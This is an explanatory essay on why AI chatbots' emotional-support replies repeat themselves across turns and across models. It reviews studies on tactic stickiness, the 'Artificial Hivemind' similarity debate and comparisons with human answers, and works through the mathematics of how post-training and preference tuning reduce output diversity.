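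### Longer replies have more to repeat

A supporter who does more in each turn will repeat more by chance. Let $p_k$ be the share of turns that contain tactic $k$. If each turn were independent of the one before, the expected stickiness, pooled over all tactics, would be

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k^2}{\sum_k p_k}$$

If all ten tactics are equally common, the stickiness expected by chance is the average number of tactics per turn divided by ten. The human supporters' turns averaged 21 words and 1.97 tactics, so chance would give them a stickiness of about 0.20. The chance level is higher when some tactics are more common than others. Because 42% of their turns contained a question, it must be at least 0.22, which leaves at most about 0.04 of their measured 0.27 to explain.

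In a separate test by Zhan and colleagues, two small Qwen3 models averaged 70 and 75 words and about 4.5 tactics per turn before any special training. At that number of tactics, chance would give a stickiness of at least 0.45. The models scored 0.51 and 0.57, exceeding chance by at most 0.06 and 0.10 respectively, which is about as much as humans exceed it.

In this test, the researchers gave the Qwen3 models human conversations up to a certain point, asked for the next turn, and compared that turn with the human supporter's previous one. Because a human wrote the previous turn, the score couldn't reflect a model repeating itself. Yet the Qwen3 models scored about the same as the older models did in their own conversations. A stickiness of around 0.5 is therefore roughly what any supporter would get by using four or five common tactics in each turn.

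If the older models used about as many tactics per turn as Qwen3, most of the gap between 0.27 and 0.5 comes from how many tactics they used per turn. One of the older models gave advice in 89% of its turns, so a turn with advice would be followed by another about 89% of the time even if the model had no tendency to repeat itself.

Zhan and colleagues use a better test, comparing how often each tactic appears after a turn that contained it with how often it appears after a turn that didn't. If turns were independent, the two rates would be equal no matter how long the replies were. The rates were fairly close for people, but the researchers call the gap for the models "dramatic". So reply length can't be the whole explanation for the models' repetition.

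This comparison has its own weakness, because it pools different conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives advice in 90% of turns in half of its conversations and 30% of turns in the other half, and that no turn influences the next. Advice would still follow advice 75% of the time, but follow a turn without advice only 37.5% of the time. WildChat users brought many kinds of problems, while the human supporters all dealt with problems at work in a four-minute format, so differences between conversations probably inflate the models' gap more than the human supporters'.

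The models seem to carry tactics over from turn to turn more than people do, but "twice as much" overstates the difference. The cause may matter little to the person seeking comfort. The woman with the estranged sister gets validation and advice every time, whether the model is repeating the tactics of its last reply or using every tactic in each reply. But the cause matters for a remedy, since shorter replies might remove much of the repetition.

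Low stickiness isn't a sign of good support either. When a model rated the same turns for empathy from 1 to 5, the human supporters scored 2.90 and the untrained Qwen3 models scored 3.60 and 3.75.

### Do people mind within one conversation?

The evidence that repetition puts people off is thin. In 69 of the *SENSE-7* conversations, Zhan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.287 between stickiness and the user's willingness to use the chatbot again. They tested stickiness and a second measure of variety against four ratings each, and this was the only one of the eight correlations to reach significance (p = 0.017). It would not be significant after a standard correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. All four correlations with stickiness were negative, which weakly supports the theory, but the four ratings came from the same people at the same moment and would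 tend to be correlated anyway.

Causation could also be reversed, with users who are hard to help drawing out more of the same advice. For comparison, *SENSE-7* found a correlation of 0.602 between a user's overall rating of the chatbot's empathy and wanting to use it again for the same task. That rating predicted their answer much better than whether the tactics varied.

Zhan and colleagues also write that perceived empathy diminishes across turns, citing *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024). That study can't show a decline, because participants rated their partner's empathy only once, after the conversation. Its ratings of whole conversations do differ from the usual ratings of single replies, where raters tend to prefer the models. In 155 conversations about news articles, people gave chatbots 4.04 out of 7 for empathy and human partners 5.42. But participants could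 see the label "Bot:" on the chatbot's messages, which may have lowered its ratings by itself.

*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had 29 young Koreans exchange increasingly personal disclosures with GPT-4o in three stages of about 15 minutes, then interviewed them. Many described the replies as indiscriminate agreement that didn't engage with what they had said. One participant wrote about becoming depressed during the pandemic and then having another difficult period. GPT-4o answered that it sounded like a lot, said it was glad about the participant's club activities, and asked to move on to the next question. The interviews suggest that people tire of generic validation within an hour. They don't show how many turns this takes, and the fixed list of 33 prompts probably made GPT-4o sound more like an interviewer than it otherwise would.

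### Weeks of daily use

The best long-term evidence is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, which sounded anywhere from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned each person to emotional or political conversations.

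Participants' ratings of how understood by the AI and connected to it they felt fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with the warmer versions. Participants first rated the model 3.9 points more likeable in emotional conversations than in political ones, but that gap shrank by about 0.2 points per conversation, which would close it by the twentieth. They also rated the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones, but that gap shrank from 11 points to 4.

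These declines are small, and Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether the replies repeated themselves. But people found the colder versions slightly *more* engaging over time, which wouldn't happen if fading novelty were the only cause. Something about the warmth itself seems to have become tiresome, plausibly because it was expressed in the same way each time.

Some people who tired of the model still wanted to use it. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and 23% of participants fitted a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. Participants who had emotional conversations came to rely on the model more than those who discussed politics, with the gap widening from 7 points to 10. Those who had emotional conversations also ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). A company that tracks only whether users return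 could therefore miss a decline in how well its chatbot comforts them.

Smaller studies differ on whether people like a chatbot more or less with repeated use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates large language models. Over that time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise, found that opinions of it improved modestly with repeated use. But 18 participants did not finish the study, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the chatbot. A coaching chatbot also has new step counts to discuss each week, so it can vary what it says more easily than a chatbot that offers comfort.

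### Memory and matched personalities

A chatbot with access to last week's conversation could avoid repeating the advice it gave then. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a model with access to their earlier chats. These participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the model without access, but they did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful, and their emotional health was no better. The warm versions seemed personalised even to people whose model had no access to earlier chats, so warmth may already create much of the sense of personalisation that memory is supposed to provide. The trial did not test whether memory makes the tactics themselves more varied.

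Hong and colleagues tried matching the chatbot's personality to the user's. In their first study, participants felt closer to a chatbot with the opposite personality, though the groups were small. In a second study, with 53 people, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it, with instructions to sound natural and avoid indiscriminate agreement. The replies did sound more natural, but the rewriting also seems to have made them more flattering, as words of agreement became 98% more frequent with a matched personality and 25% more frequent with an opposite one.

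All these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Stickiness in a model's own conversations is known only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all released in 2023, and the comparison of empathy in whole conversations used the first two. The work on memory and matched personalities used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, from 2024. Newer models may vary their tactics better, but they are probably no less warm. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral version in their trial to the moderately warm one, which produced the strongest attachment.

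## Do different models give the same answers?

The woman whose sister returned her letter unopened might tire of one chatbot and try another. People also consult more than one friend, and if the first says to write again, the second may say to leave it alone. A second chatbot is useful in this way only if its answers differ from the first one's. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from competing companies, but their developers train them on much of the same public text and by similar methods. Agreement between two of them may therefore be weaker evidence of good advice than agreement between two friends.

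Most of the research on this question uses general requests, such as for a metaphor or tips for living on little money. Only a few studies compare how different models comfort people.

### How close are two replies?

Most of these studies compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. For example, a toy program could score replies to the writer whose father died and whose brother stopped answering calls. Each reply would get three numbers, for how much it concerns the death, the brother and professional help.

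- Reply A offers condolences and suggests a letter to the brother: (4, 3, 0).
- Reply B says less about the death and more about the letter: (3, 4, 0).
- Reply C offers condolences and suggests a grief counsellor: (4, 0, 3).

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

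Each list here has length 5, because $4^2 + 3^2 = 5^2$. So A and B score $(12 + 12)/25 = 0.96$, and A and C score $16/25 = 0.64$.

A and C give different advice but still score 0.64, because both talk about the same death. Any two sensible replies to one message will have some similarity of this kind. Much of the dispute over whether models agree comes down to how much of it to expect. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them has such a tidy meaning.)

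### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known comparison, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended queries from the WildChat logs and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they analysed in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at a temperature of 1. The queries include "How do I understand what I want?", but all are in English and 15 to 200 characters long, which leaves out the long accounts of trouble that people post on support forums.

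In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models sometimes gave the same answer, character for character.

In another test, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers to a query, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 that were most alike. If each model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average, the 50 came from about eight models.

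In one example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 looks high only because Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to different queries. A blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen have almost nothing in common, whoever writes them. A better baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief.

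Schaeffer and colleagues measured this baseline in two ways, using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. For 50 queries, a program grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 queries, Claude Fable 5 instead read 100 answers to each query and named the main idea of every answer.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
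| Same query, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, all pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | – | 81% | 61% |

So a cosine similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea. Cosine similarity is a modest guide to shared ideas in general. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair with the shared idea scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

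Part of the original finding still holds. Pairs of answers to the same query pass 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as different-idea pairs under the first method and 3.1 times as often under the second. If 20% of different-idea pairs and all same-idea pairs pass 0.8, then about half of all pairs must share an idea for 61% to pass overall. If 32% of different-idea pairs pass, the share is about 43%. The true shares would be higher, since some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8.

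However, the 61% comes from answers that the same model gave to the same query, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. The remaining excess is therefore evidence that individual models repeat themselves. Between different models, average similarity ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. The low end is about the same as for two answers with different ideas, so the least similar models in the study may agree no more than such answers do, although the most similar models clearly agree more.

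The count of eight models is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the count would be about 22, since a random 50 of the 1,250 answers has a 12.5% chance of leaving out any given model. Eight falls between that and the minimum of one.

The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because models wrote all the answers in it. If models share a style, their answers will look more alike than different people's would, even when the ideas differ, and the baseline will hide some of the homogenization. Human answers to the same queries would solve this problem, but Jiang and colleagues collected none. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, suspected that a majority of the paid participants had submitted text from a language model, and left the results out.

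Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a few weeks after the critique. Schaeffer and colleagues had quoted the phrase "just two primary clusters", and Jiang and colleagues now call the weaver cluster "a secondary one". They also acknowledge that some convergence between models is "statistically expected", that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that embeddings may miss some of the variety in creative answers, but they still describe the effect as pronounced.

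### Counting ideas instead of distances

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the time example directly by collecting 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and having Claude label what each answer compares time to. A river appears in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. In the answers from the original study's 43 models, a river appears in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

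So the answers have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The description of two clusters was wrong, but correcting it makes the example look more uniform. If the shares are similar across models, someone who asks two of them for a metaphor about time will get a river from both 65% to 81% of the time. This is better evidence of agreement between models than the embedding scores, because it concerns what the answers say.

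Answers about time are unusually uniform, though. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics and found that the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, 36% about friendship and 23% about nature. "Time is a river" is also an ancient human metaphor, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do.

To summarise a spread of ideas in one figure, Schaeffer and colleagues use the effective number. If idea $i$ has share $p_i$, the effective number is

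$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

It gives the number of equally common ideas that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. Suppose 100 replies advise the grieving writer about the brother, and 80 suggest a letter, 10 suggest asking a relative to step in and 10 suggest waiting. The sum is

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.64$$

and $e^{0.64} \approx 1.9$. Although the replies contain three ideas, they are about as diverse as two equally common ones. Three equally common ideas would give exactly 3.

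If the replies were split evenly between suggesting a letter and suggesting waiting, the effective number would be 2, almost the same as in the original case. But a second chatbot would then disagree with the first half the time, whereas in the original case four replies in five suggest a letter. The effective number is therefore more informative alongside the share of the most common idea.

The answer also depends on how one counts replies that offer several ideas. The effective number of time metaphors is 6.23 if every metaphor in every reply counts, but only 1.86 among the 617 replies that offer a single metaphor. Most of the rare metaphors come from 132 replies that list several, nearly always with an explicit introduction. Only five of the 15 models wrote such lists, and three Gemini models did so more than 80% of the time.

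The same problem would arise with comfort. If every distressed person received the same five suggestions, the effective number would be 5, even though the replies were identical. Each person could still choose among the suggestions.

Newer models don't seem to repeat themselves less. The 15 models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on the metaphor prompts, in line with the original study, though rewording the prompts raised the measured variety. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that more capable models give less varied answers to the Hivemind queries, with a correlation of −0.59 between variety and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This correlation across models can't show that capability itself reduces variety.

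### Comparisons with human answers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supply much of the missing human comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About three people had answered each prompt. They had 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding program as Jiang and colleagues.

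| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

On this measure, someone who seeks a second view from another chatbot gets roughly half of the extra variety that a second person would provide. Compared with the similarity between one model's repeated answers, similarity is 0.107 lower between two models' answers and 0.200 lower between two people's answers.

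In 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models, the models' answers were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models whose answers often became incoherent outside English, and embedding programs score incoherent text as diverse. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. It is also one of the three languages that the models translated into worst. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the more alike its own answers in that language were, which fits the finding about capability.

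Length is a bigger concern because the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues checked whether length mattered for answers from a single model by cutting every text to its first 500 characters, and the gap between models and people barely changed. They did not repeat the check for answers from different models, so length could explain part of that smaller gap of 0.093. They also did not test closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

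People's answers (0.657) were also less alike than the critique's *different-idea* answers (0.70 to 0.72). This suggests that the critique's baseline did include some shared model style, but the comparison is only suggestive because the prompts and languages differed.

Models may also agree about what is important in a text. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares 18 model set-ups with human readers on which sentences of a text matter. The models agreed with each other several times more than with the readers, and no model agreed with readers more than another reader did. People usually agree little with each other on this task, and in older research the same people chose different sentences when they repeated it.

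Someone offering comfort also chooses which part of a message to respond to. The grieving writer mentions a death, a silent brother, sleeplessness and a feeling of failure, and one friend may ask about the brother while another worries about the sleep. If models judge messages of distress as they judge other texts, a second chatbot would tend to respond to the same part as the first. This is an extrapolation, since the study did not test replies to people in distress.

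### How different models comfort people

Gueorguieva and colleagues found the template in three model families, and much less often in people. It covers the form of a reply but not its content, so two models could both follow it and still give the woman with the estranged sister opposite advice. One might tell her to write again and the other to wait a year.

Kumar and colleagues compared newer models. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as well as people, comfort a simulated conversation partner who was dealing with a parent's cancer diagnosis, a death in the family or one of three problems at work. They collected 100 conversations from each model.

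The researchers defined a message's novelty as 1 minus its similarity to the closest match from another supporter in the same scenario. For the models, "another supporter" meant another run of the same model. Novelty averaged 0.18 to 0.20 for the models and 0.44 for a random sample of people, so the average similarity between a message and its closest match was about 0.8 for the models and 0.56 for people.

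Some of the gap in novelty between ordinary people and the models may come from skill. The best-scoring tenth of the human conversations had a novelty of only 0.35 to 0.38, which suggests that people who comfort well sound more alike. Skill would then account for a fifth to two fifths of the gap. The set-up may also contribute, because every run of a model had the same short instructions and a fairly low temperature (0.7).

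The novelty scores compare each model only with itself. One can compare the models with each other by how often they used each kind of supportive move. Kumar and colleagues matched every sentence to its two closest themes in a list they derived from the human messages, then grouped the themes into ten kinds of move. The table gives the five most common kinds as percentages of all moves.

| Kind of move | People (random sample) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
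|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 10.8 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 15.3 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 17.8 |
| Affirming | 21.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Giving advice | 18.9 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Showing understanding | 8.5 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 12.3 |

The three newer models use very similar mixes of the ten kinds of moves, although they come from two companies. Changing about 6% of GPT-5.1's moves would give it the same mix as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Matching GPT-4o, an older model from its own company, would mean changing 18%, and matching the people would mean changing 28%.

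The shared form also seems to have changed. GPT-4o gave advice nearly as often as it validated feelings, whereas the newer models validated more than twice as often as they advised. About a fifth of the newer models' moves encouraged the person to say more, which models rarely do in single replies to forum posts. The setup probably contributed to this pattern, since the instructions described the exercise as practice in empathic communication and the simulated partner wanted to feel heard. But GPT-4o had the same setup, so the setup can't explain why the newer models differ from it in the same direction.

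## Why does training make models' replies more alike?

A base model can answer a message of distress in many different ways. The chatbot a developer makes from it usually restates the trouble, validates the feelings and perhaps advises, much as competing chatbots do. Post-training must therefore remove much of the variety. Preference tuning, the stage usually suspected, can't be the whole explanation, because in one version of the open model Olmo 3, nearly all of the loss came before preference tuning began. But a sound mathematical argument shows that preference tuning can narrow a model's replies even when it works exactly as intended.

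### What preference tuning aims for

Preference tuning gives every possible answer a reward, a number that stands for how much the judges would like it. A model trained on reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. They look for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

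Here $y$ is a complete answer to one message, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The probability of that answer is $\pi_0(y)$ before preference tuning and $\pi(y)$ afterwards. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved and is zero if they haven't changed. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this change is penalized. The lower it is, the further the model can move from its starting point for a small gain in reward.

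To find the best probabilities, imagine taking a sliver of probability from one answer and giving it to another. At the optimum no such transfer can help, so an extra sliver must be worth the same on every answer. Its worth on answer $y$ is the derivative of the expression above with respect to $\pi(y)$:

$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta$$

Setting this equal to the same constant for every answer and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

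$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned probability of an answer is thus its old probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. The result is standard, and both main methods of preference tuning aim for this optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof and points out that no answer's probability falls to zero if it started above zero. That is a weak guarantee, since an answer can become so improbable that no user will ever see it.

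The ratio between two answers is easier to interpret, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. For example, a model might have three replies to the writer whose father died. One sympathises, one asks a question and one offers practical help, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the judges value them equally and nothing else affects the reward, ideal preference tuning keeps them in those proportions. Any narrowing among them must come from a difference in reward or from training that misses the optimum.

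### A taste for familiar text

One source of such differences is typicality bias, the tendency of judges to prefer familiar-sounding text apart from its quality. Psychologists have long known that people like what they have met before and trust what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add this tendency to the reward. They use an answer's probability under the base model as a stand-in for its familiarity:

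$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is what the judges would think of the answer without it. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_0(y)}$ is the same as $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

So any positive bias raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. For the three equally good replies, the calculation is as follows.

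| Reply | Before | Cubed | After, divided by the total of 0.160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Practical help | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

After training, two people who send the same message get the same reply 64% of the time, up from 38%, and the effective number of replies falls from 2.8 to 1.9. This happens even though no judge thinks sympathy is better than a question. The effect is like choosing among whole replies at a third of the original temperature, except that training has built the change into the model.

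The power applies to each exact text rather than to each kind of reply. This could matter a great deal for comfort, because condolences come in a few stock wordings while every personal story is different. Suppose that half of a base model's replies are condolences, in five wordings with a probability of 0.1 each, and half are stories, in fifty versions with a probability of 0.01 each. With a power of 2, the condolences add up to $5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$ and the stories to $50 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$, so condolences make up 91% of the replies. The numbers are invented, but the formula penalises any kind of comfort that is worded differently each time.

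There is decent evidence that the bias exists. *Verbalized Sampling* tests for it using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher probability under a base model, was rated more helpful more often than chance would predict. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

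However, a clear answer may be both more helpful and more probable than an equally correct but muddled one, so part of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. Familiar wording might also help when comforting someone, since a grieving person may not want to puzzle over an original remark.

It is also uncertain how strongly the bias narrows a model's output. The measured $\alpha$ applies to the *average* log-probability per word or fragment, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 150 fragments, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.0038 on the total. A power of 3 would then require a $\beta$ of about 0.002. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used 0.05, which would give a power of 1.08 and leave the three replies at about 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19. This conversion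 is rough, but it shows that the same bias could change a model's output greatly or hardly at all, depending on $\beta$, which companies seldom publish.

### How a slight preference becomes a single peak

Small differences in reward can narrow a model's output even if judges have no preference for the familiar, because the formula puts those differences in an exponent. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work through a case with a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. If two answers start out equally probable and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimum makes it $e^{100}$ times as probable (a number with 44 digits), so the other answer effectively disappears.

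A higher $\beta$ softens this without removing it. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7. If sympathy had that advantage over the other two replies to the grieving writer, its share would rise from 50% to 88%. (Reward scales differ between projects, so the same $\beta$ can be strict in one and lenient in another.)

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, so neither better optimisation nor more computing power would prevent it. They find a similar problem when all good answers earn equal rewards, as in mathematics, where a correct answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one correct method starts out a thousand times as probable as another, training preserves that ratio, and users will in practice see only the first. The conference version of *KL-Regularized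 Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the more careful claim that common settings "tend to" produce concentrated targets. This wording is better because a suitable $\beta$ and similar rewards can preserve several peaks.

The most probable answer after training need not be the one that was most common at the start. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out nearly seven times as probable as an answer with a reward of 1. The common answer stays ahead if $\beta$ is above 0.13, and the rarer one overtakes it if $\beta$ is lower. Typicality bias exaggerates existing habits, but training that weights reward heavily can make an unusual way of comforting people dominant.

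#### Averaging many judges

The exponential also works against minority tastes. Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B depends on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose 60% of judges prefer a reply that offers sympathy first and 40% prefer one that asks what happened. The reward model fits this split with a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. If the two replies start out equally probable, the odds in favour of sympathy after tuning are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With a $\beta$ of 1, 60% of replies offer sympathy first, which matches the judges' split. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the tuned model asks what happened less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of judges preferred that reply.

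A single reward can't distinguish a population split between two firm tastes from one in which everyone mildly prefers sympathy. In both cases 60% of the comparisons favor sympathy, but in the first a large minority gets the wrong kind of comfort. Collecting more comparisons from the same population only measures the 60% more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as preference data grows. The problem should be serious in emotional support, where even the clinicians OpenAI recruited agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

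#### Narrowing on the way to the optimum

In practice, training proceeds in small steps and may never reach the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the steps themselves favour answers that are already common. When training maximizes average reward, the update to an answer's score is its current probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward.

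Suppose 40% of a model's replies are useless and earn 0. The other 60% earn 1 and consist of sympathy (30%), questions (18%) and practical help (12%). The average reward is 0.6, so each good reply exceeds it by 0.4. Multiplying 0.4 by each type's share gives updates of 0.12 for sympathy, 0.072 for questions and 0.048 for practical help. Sympathy gets the largest update because it is the most common, although all three earn the same reward. Its share then grows relative to the other two, which makes the next update more lopsided. The drift slows as the useless replies disappear, because the good ones then exceed the average by less.

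The penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts the collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable under this objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a small simulation in which ordinary reinforcement learning kept both of two equally rewarded groups of answers whenever the penalty was above zero. Self-distillation, a newer method, lost one group however large the penalty was. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and uses it to grade new attempts word by word. Attempts that resemble this answer, which is usually a common one, get better grades. If developers used this method for supportive replies, it could narrow their range even where ordinary preference tuning would not.

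### Variety that disappears before preference tuning

Early experiments seemed to confirm that preference tuning made replies more alike. Robert Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from models based on Meta's first LLaMA. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback gave much less varied answers than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. But because the comparison started with fine-tuned models, it couldn't detect any loss of variety from fine-tuning itself. The fine-tuned model in the instruction-following tests had learned by imitating answers from an older OpenAI model, so its answers may already have varied little.

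Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of output diversity from the base model onwards. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, programming and questions about contested values. They measured variety of meaning as the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt.

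Olmo 3 has two main lines, Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
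|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference tuning is therefore not the only cause of homogenization, and it contributes little in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines mainly to the examples that each model imitated. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million synthetic answers by two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B (Alibaba) and DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), while the Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources. A model that imitates two narrow sources well will also give narrow answers, so preference tuning may have little variety left to remove.

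The two lines are not independent, though. Instruct training started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, when 38% of the base model's variety remained. Further fine-tuning raised that to 62%, and preference tuning then lowered it to 39%. The 38% loss in the table therefore combines an initial 62% loss with a partial recovery. This weakens the comparison between the lines but supports the view that examples matter, because the same kind of training first removed variety and then restored some of it. So developers could also use human-written examples to restore variety.

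The replies became less varied in meaning, but their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so. On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

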